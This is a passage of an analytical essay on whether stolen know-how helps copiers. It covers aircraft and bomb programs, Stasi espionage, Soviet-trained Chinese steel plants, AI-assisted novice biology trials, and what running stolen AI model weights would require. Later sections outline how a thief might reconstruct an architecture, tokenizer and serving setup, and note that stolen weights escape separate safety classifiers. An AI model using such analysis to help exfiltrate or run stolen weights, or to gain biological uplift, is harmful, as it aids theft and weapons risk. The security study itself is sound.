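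Components also have to be more exact. In the 1900s, self-taught mechanics could build an aircraft engine in a repair shop. Only a handful of producers can make a modern turbofan, the type of jet engine that fighters use. A difference of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around one of its rotating parts can affect the whole system. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

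The number of parts is a rough guide to difficulty at best. Tupolev's staff recorded about 105,000 parts in a bomber of the 1940s, more than Gilli and Gilli give for combat aircraft a decade later, although a heavy bomber is larger than a fighter and people may count parts differently. Software also fits the argument badly in one way, because a thief can copy 5.6 million lines of code as exactly as a thousand. He can't as easily copy the ability to change the code when his radar or engine differs from the original.

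Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete, despite several unfavorable circumstances. From 1991 to 2018 China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, despite having access to world markets and carrying out more cyber espionage than any other country. Their companion article in The Diplomat, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), says that China lagged in stealth, turbofan engines and aerospace software, and that the engine of its J-15 naval fighter had serious problems. It adds that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that meant one failure in a thousand flights, 100 aircraft each flying 100 times a year would have about ten failures a year.

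Two cases a century apart can't show that complexity made the difference, since much else had also changed. A country may build poor engines, for example, because its engineers lack experience or because it can't get the right alloys and machine tools, and slow progress looks the same either way. Gilli and Gilli also cite the trouble that Google and Microsoft had in competing with Apple's phones and tablets. Google is an odd example, since its Android software runs most of the world's smartphones.

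In *Correspondence*, Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's article in the journal that had published it. The article had quoted Michael Horowitz as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had criticized his warning that military technology might become "lootable". Horowitz expected closer ties between military and commercial technology to make copying easier, while Gilli and Gilli think the main difficulty is making the parts work together, wherever they come from.

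Copying can also be worthwhile for a country that never matches the best. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a paper from MITRE, an American research organization that works for the government, finds that China's military puts most of its technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere. It acquires them by reverse engineering, purchase and theft, and the paper attributes the Chinese military's current position mostly to this strategy. Gilli and Gilli could accept this, because their claim concerns the most advanced weapons.

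China's engines have also improved since 2019. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'* reports that engine problems held back the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, but that the aircraft has since received the WS-15, a Chinese turbofan. The J-20 grew out of a program that began in the 1990s, so China took about three decades to build a modern fighter with a modern engine of its own. The barrier that Gilli and Gilli described delayed China but did not stop it. The remaining gap is harder to judge, because an engine that flies may still wear out early or be difficult to produce in quantity, and China does not publish the figures needed to measure it.

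### What it costs when the owner helps

In all these cases the copiers had no help from the makers. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), the economist David Teece studied companies that wanted the recipient to succeed. He measured the value of the resources they used to get a manufacturing technology working in a plant in another country. If documents were enough, the transfer would cost little more than copying and mailing them.

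Teece counted the cost of engineers' time spent passing on and adapting the design, help from research staff, worker training, and losses before a new plant ran properly. Across 26 projects, these costs averaged 19 percent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent. They tended to be lower when the owner had transferred the technology before and when the recipient had more manufacturing experience.

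The average shows that transferring know-how takes substantial work even between willing partners. It does not show how much of that work involved tacit knowledge, because adapting a design to local materials costs money even when everyone understands the design. The 19 percent figure also can't be used to compare copying with inventing, because Teece measured the cost of transfer against the cost of the new project, not against the cost of the research that first produced the technology. A thief would have to do much of the same work without the owner's engineers, and would probably spend more. But transfer costs varied so widely that for some technologies the thief's costs might still be small.

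### What East Germany's spies were worth

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. Its officers logged every item of scientific and technical information the informants sent, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) uses the database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. A working paper (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) describes the data and presents an earlier version of the estimates.

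The database lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Most informants were engineers or other employees with science degrees, often in middle-ranking jobs. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive, at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied more than 5,000. Stasi evaluators described each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match 151,627 of the items to 16 sectors of industry. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

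They then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. They measured the gap in each sector by dividing West German productivity by East German productivity. They tested whether this gap narrowed more over the next three years in sectors that had received more information, relative to their output, in the previous three. The calculation allowed for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected all sectors in the same year, the size of the existing gap, and patents as a measure of each country's own research.

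Sectors that received more information did catch up more. But the Stasi may have sent its spies wherever East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at the information expected from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed with later trends in mind. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. They also repeated the calculation for 18 other developed countries, which had not received the stolen information, and found no general effect on those countries' gaps with West Germany.

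The published article estimates that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 percent, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) is about 1.15, and values it at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The effect was less than half as large in the working paper, so its size evidently depends a good deal on the method. Both estimates are small compared with the productivity gap, since West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

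A few items seem to have accounted for much of the gain. Stasi evaluators rated some of the information on a five-point scale and gave the top grade to only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed. In the working paper, these items had by far the largest effect per item, while the "average" and "valuable" items that made up most of the collection had no clear effect. However, items rated as having low value also seemed to help.

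In Glitz and Meyersson's economy-wide data, information helped most in the sectors where East Germany was least far behind. They divided the cases into four groups by the size of the gap with West Germany. In the group with the smallest gap, a given amount of information narrowed it about six times as much as in the third group, and in the group furthest behind they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that researchers and engineers in the more advanced sectors had more absorptive capacity, as Holloway had argued about the Soviet physicists who used Fuchs's papers.

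This interpretation is plausible but not proven. Glitz and Meyersson measured the productivity of each East German sector, not the skills of its engineers. A sector may lag because it has old machines or poor materials, which would also prevent it from using a stolen process, however good its engineers were. With only 16 sectors, a few unusual ones could also affect the comparison. Still, ordinary research tends to bring larger returns in industries that are further behind, so the result does not simply reflect a general tendency of advanced sectors to gain more from new knowledge.

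The computer and electronics sector received more stolen information than any other, yet in 1989 its productivity was still about five times as high in West Germany as in East Germany. The working paper estimates that without espionage the ratio would have been between six and seven, which would make electronics one of the sectors that gained most. But this estimate assumes that information was equally useful in every sector. The same paper finds that information helped least in sectors far behind the West, as electronics was, so the true gain was probably smaller.

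East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip also suggests limits to copying. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a leading East German technology company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. In 1988 informants delivered technology for the chip and information on how to manufacture such circuits, which according to Stasi records helped to "partly realize" the request. As OODA Loop reports, the historian Kristie Macrakis contrasts the country's earlier success in copying IBM's 360 computer with its attempt to make this chip, which demanded vastly more. Her explanation fits Gilli and Gilli's view that copying becomes harder as products become more complex.

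Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, partly because a company that relied on stolen designs may have had good reason not to describe its products publicly. If the effect is real, though, a country that used stolen information to copy others' products could become less able to improve on them.

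### Steel plants with and without teachers

East German engineers mostly had to use what they received without help from the people who had produced it. In China in the 1950s, some steel plants had help from the producers of their machinery, while others received the same kind of machinery with no one to teach them how to use it. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows these plants over forty years.

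The Soviet Union agreed to help China build the 156 Projects, large industrial sites modeled on Soviet ones. Twenty of them were for steel and contained 304 plants in total. Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and blueprints, along with about three years of training from Soviet experts. But the machines and experts almost always arrived late, and the plants used old Chinese equipment in the meantime. In July 1960, after the two governments had fallen out, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machinery. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

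Much of the difference between these Chinese copies of a Soviet steel plant appears to have been due to chance. Three plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to duplicate the same plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace for Taiyuan, and the Soviet side never replaced it. The Soviet experts came late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They had time to train the workers at Baotou but not at Tangshan. A specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same furnace, he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", with many flaws and enormous waste.

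Giorcelli and Li compared each plant with its own earlier performance and with other plants in the same year. The three groups had very similar output, productivity and staff before the machinery was due to arrive, and had been developing in the same way.

For the first two years, plants with only Soviet machines produced no more than plants with neither machines nor training, probably because their workers were still learning to operate the machines. After seven years they produced 12 percent more. Then the advantage shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer detectable. After two years, plants that had also received training produced 7.9 percent more than plants with only machines. The difference grew to 19 percent after twenty years and 49 percent after forty. Productivity followed a similar pattern.

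Everyday practice was part of the reason. Soviet experts had introduced a way of sampling molten metal that cut the time to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch during production. They also taught engineers to maintain machinery before it broke down. Trained plants threw away less steel, and their customers rejected less of it.

The larger difference appeared when the Soviet machines became obsolete. By the late 1960s steelmakers elsewhere were blowing oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon and casting steel continuously instead of in separate molds. China had little access to foreign technology at the time, but trained plants still developed and adopted the new methods. They also set up schools for technicians and employed more engineers. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to adopt these methods than plants that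 had received nothing from the Soviet Union. China's aircraft industry also had difficulty moving beyond Soviet designs after the split. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* describes how the industry kept producing Soviet designs of the 1950s with modest refinements, and used reverse engineering where it lacked technical information.

The figures come from a planned economy in which managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li relied on internal reports that others in the industry checked, and they found a similar pattern in separate records of new technology. Government favoritism toward the trained plants after 1960 could also explain the results. Giorcelli and Li found no sign that these plants received more materials, more loans or easier targets, though they could not observe every kind of favor.

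This study does more than any other evidence on industrial copying to address the objection that slow copiers merely lack machines or materials. Both groups had the same Soviet machinery and used similar amounts of coke and iron, but only one kept improving.

This evidence does not separate tacit knowledge from written knowledge. The training included classes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning methods and statistics, all of which the experts could have left behind in textbooks. They also brought technical data, and took their materials with them when they left. In 1957 fewer than 35 percent of the engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school, so even lessons that were routine elsewhere could make a large difference. The experts' presence clearly mattered, but some of their value may have come from teaching what a good technical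 college would teach.

### How far the findings agree

The studies suggest, with some important qualifications, that stolen information helps a country that is already close behind, while one that is far behind needs teachers. Equipment without training did help the Chinese plants for more than a decade. None of those plants received training without machines, so we can't tell from the study what the experts would have achieved with the old Chinese equipment. The East German result is about the value of each item of information, so a sector that was far behind might still have gained something from an enormous number of items, as electronics may have done.

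The two main studies also measured different things. Glitz and Meyersson estimated how more information affected the productivity of whole sectors, whereas Giorcelli and Li compared individual plants. The trained plants' 49 percent is about three times East Germany's 15 percent, but that ratio does not measure the relative value of training and espionage.

But the findings are consistent if training builds the ability to use outside knowledge, and using stolen information depends on that ability. East Germany was an industrial country with its own engineers and research institutes, so its better sectors could use documents that came without explanation. Tupolev's bureau was in a similar position in 1945. The Chinese steel plants had few trained people, and the plants that received no Soviet instruction could run a modern furnace but not develop its successor. Teece's finding that transfers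 cost less when the recipient was experienced also fits this explanation.

A copier's lack of know-how therefore mattered most when it tried to improve on the original. Much like someone who has stolen a model's weights, the plants with only machines had a working product and could use it, though not very well at first. Their advantage lasted as long as the product was modern. That was about ten years because steelmaking changed slowly, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months.

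## Experiments that gave outsiders the written knowledge without the practice

The countries that copied bombs and bombers differed in money, urgency, materials and trained staff, so their histories can't show how much missing skill mattered by itself. An experimenter can choose what people are given and keep other conditions the same. In the 1960s three physicists at Livermore tried to design an atomic bomb from published sources. In 2025, 153 novices in Massachusetts tried to learn laboratory biology without a teacher, half of them with help from AI models.

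### Three physicists and the open literature

Livermore began its Nth Country Experiment in May 1964, when four countries had nuclear weapons and American officials were wondering how many more would get them. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

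It chose people who knew little about the subject. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished doctorates in other areas of physics and agreed to work on the bomb part-time. Robert Selden, an army officer whose doctorate was on liquid helium, joined them in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden did not remember hearing of implosion, and all he knew about explosives was that one of them was called TNT. At his job interview he tried to mention all the nuclear physics he knew, and found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

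The three could read anything unclassified, including a large literature on shock waves, explosives and reactors that had appeared since 1945. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits much of this literature to an American program to spread civilian nuclear technology. The students also knew that a bomb would work, which the designers at wartime Los Alamos did not.

The participants could not talk to weapons designers about the project. When they wanted an experiment or a difficult calculation, they described it in writing and sent the request through a single contact to a committee of senior Livermore staff. The committee worked out what the result would have been and wrote back, filling the role of the engineers and technicians a real country would have employed.

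In December 1964 the physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb. They had a complete design a year later but kept working, because they felt that whatever they submitted had to work and expected to finish the remaining calculations in a month or two. The calculations took much longer but unexpectedly gave them a far better understanding of the bomb. They wrote afterward that they would have submitted a design like the earlier one if they had known how long the calculations would take. They submitted a final version in September 1966 and a full report that December. Frank puts the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years. The physicists estimated that half a person-year of this went into writing the report.

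The designers believed they could have designed a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner, but they had preferred implosion partly because it was a more sophisticated and appealing problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

Censors removed Frank's main conclusions from the released copy, but some of the review survives. Livermore's own computer codes, which the three had not been allowed to use, gave different results for some of their numbers. The reviewers also thought the bomb's performance was so sensitive to one uncertain quantity that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". The experienced designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed would have recognized the problem. Even so, Nautilus reports that after a lecture tour of government agencies, a weapons designer told the three that their bomb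 would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive, which published the declassified papers, says the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

### What the experiment assumed away

Under the rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made into any shape. This removed the casting, machining and metalworking that had given British and Soviet engineers so much trouble. Their explosive tests were also hypothetical. When they asked for one, they received the result a competent team would have measured after building the charge. A real newcomer might have spent months on failures caused by poor workmanship, without knowing whether to blame the design.

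Frank's report includes estimates of what production would take. One contributor described a complex of about ten buildings with 400 staff, which could make five to ten bombs a year. The plutonium plants would cost roughly another $60 million, but he did not estimate how long any of the buildings would take to build. Another contributor wrote that chemical engineers "would have no trouble" designing and running a processing plant. These estimates came from a laboratory that had been making weapons for more than a decade, and nobody tested them. Britain's planners had badly underestimated the staff their own program would need.

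In other ways the rules made the task harder than it would have been for a real country. The physicists spent a lot of time wording their requests and puzzling over the answers. Early on, they put off some questions and never asked others because they did not want to look foolish to senior colleagues. They also had nobody to argue with about the design, which Frank thought a serious loss.

They may still have learned something from working inside a weapons laboratory. They kept a careful record of possible leaks, and the hints in it look minor. They included an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk and a seminar notice that a secretary hurried to collect because nobody had declassified it yet. Selden once left his office because a colleague next door had started drawing on a blackboard and said the word "detonation".

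One team with no comparison group can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. This team showed that newcomers with doctorates in physics could produce a credible design for a first atomic bomb without an apprenticeship, although American designers said they needed five to ten years of training for their own, much more refined weapons. The team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, but added that they had once been just as unsure about the atomic bomb. By the time the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, issued a follow-up report, Selden had gained practical experience from nearly half a year in its fission design group.

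The result also limits how much a stolen bomb design can be worth. If three beginners could produce a design in three person-years, then by the mid-1960s stealing a similar one saved a fairly small part of the work in a program that needed thousands of people. Nautilus goes further and concludes that fissile material, not know-how, was the limiting factor. But the experiment can't show this, because nobody tried to build the bomb.

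### The argument about biological weapons

AI has made a similar dispute about biological weapons more urgent. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who both study weapons programs, argue that a lack of hands-on skill limits what people can do with published biology. Living material varies, and small differences in handling can ruin an experiment. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined past programs, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and concluded that money and materials were not enough without experienced people and an organization that let them share what they knew. Vogel criticized security analysts for judging the threat by what new techniques could do in theory while ignoring the craft and teamwork needed to use them.

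*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, objects that this treats very different skills as one barrier. They think a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills.

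As evidence they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities award in a year and the thousands of students, some still in high school, who enter an international competition in engineering biology. These numbers show that basic skill is common, which makes the need for it a weaker defense, but they don't show that anyone can learn from documents alone, since most of these people had teachers. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because the state programs that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied were trying to do much more than complete a laboratory procedure.

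AI matters to this dispute because a model can answer questions while someone works, which a manual can't. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But answering a specialist's question in writing is very different from helping a beginner complete an experiment.

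### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for the research organization Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A thief running stolen weights would have much the same access, because the classifiers are separate from the model.

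The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring genetic material. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available supplies included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

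The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks: planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Central tasks: outside forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Central tasks: actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
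| Growing cells: everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells: regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that the model cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters, or that it more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

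The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. So AI probably helped a little, mainly by helping people start the tasks and get further through them.

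The internet group shows what beginners can do with written and filmed instructions but no teacher. More than half learned to grow cells. Experts had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Very few completed all three central tasks, though 39 sessions come to only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could spend much longer. The trial also had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from not having one.

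A real program would face more obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to have taken this into account. They thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

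### Bad advice and unpracticed hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that chatbots can't teach physical skill. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video lets people see what a skilled person's hands are doing, just as the Glasgow physicists learned how to adjust a clamp by watching Checkhov. The people with AI thought it was less useful by the eighth week than they had in the second, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

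But participants could also fail because a model gave them wrong instructions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviews the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before any delicate work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. This step requires reading sequences but no manual skill, so a model should be good at it.

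In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 made the correct product, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of these 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implied.

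If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Better advice would not have removed the whole difficulty, because 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan. Still, much of what looked like missing manual skill was a mistake in explicit knowledge. Critics of MacKenzie and Spinardi could say the same of many stories about failed copies, in which nobody kept notebooks detailed enough to check.

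The participants' inexperience probably mattered as well. A trained biologist might have noticed that a sequence was wrong or asked a better question, but a beginner often couldn't. Participants who exchanged more text with the models, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

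### How quickly the results go out of date

The models in the trial were already old when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Participants received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and says that a shortage of people able to run them is a bigger obstacle than cost.

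The wrong choices of DNA are evidence about mid-2025 models and reveal very little about those of late 2026. Two findings should last longer because they don't depend on any model: the internet group's results, and the fact that people with a workable plan often failed to carry it out. A better model might help people carry out their plans, for example by explaining what went wrong from a photograph of the cells, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

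Most of the other evidence comes from work on paper or a screen, where AI has helped beginners much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet, but cautions that the benefit may be much smaller in laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also said novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, a more favorable result for AI than Active Site's. But without a comparison group, such success doesn't show how much the AI contributed. More than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow cells without AI.

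Newer models still seem to lack some of the judgment that Jia and colleagues put at the difficult end of their scale. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in laboratory research and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed, but they had trouble seeing which part of it mattered. A beginner relying on the model could not give it such a hint the way an experienced supervisor could.

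A laboratory can also avoid teaching some manual skills by having a machine do the work, as manufacturers did with PCR. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled laboratory robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. For someone with such equipment, the trials of beginners' manual skills may matter less than the accuracy of the model's instructions, which is also where models have improved most since 2025.

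## What a weight file contains and what running it requires

The beginners in Active Site's trial only had to type their questions, because other people kept the models running. Someone with a stolen copy would also have to run the model. How hard that would be depends on what the weight file contains and omits, and on how many chips the model needs.

### Results without the reasons

Trained weights work even if the engineers can't say why the decisions they made during training were right. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), describes an example. During training the model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only until the next jump. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in certain layers, and capping some of these values helped. So did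 a change to the router, the part of the model that chooses which of its sections will process each piece of text. After a jump, the engineers went back a little and for a while had the router choose with slightly older weights than the rest of the model was using. They write that a full theory of why the two remedies work "remains an open question".

Like the TEA laser developer with four conflicting theories, the engineers knew that the trick with the router worked but not why. They needed it only during training, so a thief who copied DeepSeek's weights would benefit from it without having heard of it.

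The Chinese company Moonshot AI made many decisions of this kind for its model Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), its engineers wanted the model to learn more facts from the same text. An early version answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly after training on the same encyclopedia text ten times, and 28.9 percent in a separate trial after training once on each of ten rewritten versions. The finished weights contain whatever the model learned from rewritten text, but not the comparison or the instructions for rewriting. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. A thief who took that last model would have the combined result without needing the specialists.

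Weights are therefore like a machine that anyone can duplicate almost for free, including the parts whose importance nobody has noticed. But the B-29s that Tupolev copied arrived with their engines and controls in place and could fly, whereas a weight file does nothing until a program loads it and does the right calculations in the right order.

### What the file leaves out

| Missing from the weights | Needed to run the model? | How a thief could replace it |
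|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | Yes | Infer part from the weights, find the rest by trial |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Use a public one if it matches, otherwise work it out |
| Serving software | Yes | Use open software, with new code for an unusual design |
| Instructions, message formats and tools | For full ability | Infer part, rebuild the rest |
| Training data | No | Collect or buy part, rebuild the rest |
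| Training recipe | No | Take part from published research, rebuild the rest |

The architecture is the plan of the calculations. Developers usually record its main features, such as the number of layers, in a small configuration file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that a model without this file often fails to load, "regardless of the quality of its learned weights". A thief could infer much of the architecture from the weights, which are stored as large tables of numbers whose sizes depend on the design. But different designs can have tables of the same size. A table with 8,192 columns could serve 64 units of 128 columns each or 128 units of 64. The sizes also don't show how many sections the router picks at a time, or whether the model caps certain values. The thief could try the likely possibilities, taking minutes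 for each, and see which ones make the model write sensibly.

Some mistakes would be harder to notice. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes one that arose in work to run Moonshot's next large model. An early version of the software recalculated one quantity with a slightly different formula. Every output still looked correct, but the model's internal record of the text gradually drifted from what it should have been. The programmers could fix this because they knew the right formula. A thief who didn't know it might have to compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the developer's public service, if that service offers the same model.

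A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. DeepSeek-V4 uses about 128,000 tokens. With the wrong tokenizer, a model's input and output would both be nonsense. Someone who had only the weights would face something like a substitution cipher with 128,000 symbols. That seems tedious but probably solvable, since the model's predictions show which symbols tend to follow which. Solving it may be unnecessary, because companies reuse tokenizers. DeepSeek took the one from its previous open-weight model and added a few special tokens.

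Serving software takes the most skill of anything on the list. The two main programs, vLLM and SGLang, are free, and their code is public. They need little change when a new model resembles earlier ones. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, found that most of its software already worked with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was such a model.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, could not run on existing software without changes. Most models keep a record of the text so far, adding an entry for each token and never changing the old ones, so a server can save the record and reuse it for any request that begins with the same text. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead keeps a fixed-size summary and overwrites it at every token. The programmers had to rebuild everything that saves, shares and restores the record. None of the existing code for running the model's specialized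 sections worked unchanged either.

Their first working version produced 44 tokens, or about 33 words, a second for a single user, which is much faster than anyone reads. Fifteen rounds of improvements raised the speed to about 113 tokens a second. LMSYS then trained a draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large one can check them all at once, and the speed rose to about 423. A thief who wanted to ask a stolen model questions could skip nearly all of this work. It matters much more to someone who wants to serve many people or run the model around the clock.

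The programmers also had help that a thief would lack. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and the chip company NVIDIA. The developers of vLLM, the other program, thank Moonshot in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) for showing them the design before the release and for helping to devise the new way of saving the record. Someone who stole an equally unusual model from a company that publishes nothing would have to get it running alone, unless he also had the company's serving software. Open-weight models therefore probably make running stolen weights look easier than it would be.

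But the programmers put their solutions into public code that works for any model of similar design. Anyone with the right chips can now start K3 with one command and seven options. This is the same kind of black-boxing that turned PCR into an instrument, and like the instrument, the software has its own requirements. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, says the ready-made version for NVIDIA chips needs a recent driver and one particular generation of NVIDIA's programming tools.

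AI models can now do some of the remaining work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work speeding up code for chips. In a test that gave models up to 24 hours to improve four pieces of such code, K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A thief with a slow but working copy of a strong model could use it to improve the software that runs it, or start the work with an open-weight model before the stolen one ran at all.

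Even a model that runs correctly may perform badly if it receives its input in an unfamiliar form. Developers train a model on conversations with special markers that show where the user's message ends or where a request to use a tool begins. *DeepSeek-V4* specifies a format for these requests and an extra instruction that puts the model into its most thorough mode. The software running that model must also keep its earlier reasoning when it is using tools and discard it in ordinary conversation. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to return all of the model's earlier reasoning. Getting this right is difficult even with the developer's documents. vLLM found that K3 occasionally wrote a tool request in a form that vLLM's software could not read, so the request came out empty. Such details are one reason the same weights can give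 different results on different hosts.

These formats are explicit knowledge, and a thief could recover some of them by watching the model's output. The choice of tools around the model may matter less. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own coding program and 67.3 with a public one. That is only one benchmark, and the people who ran it knew the right format.

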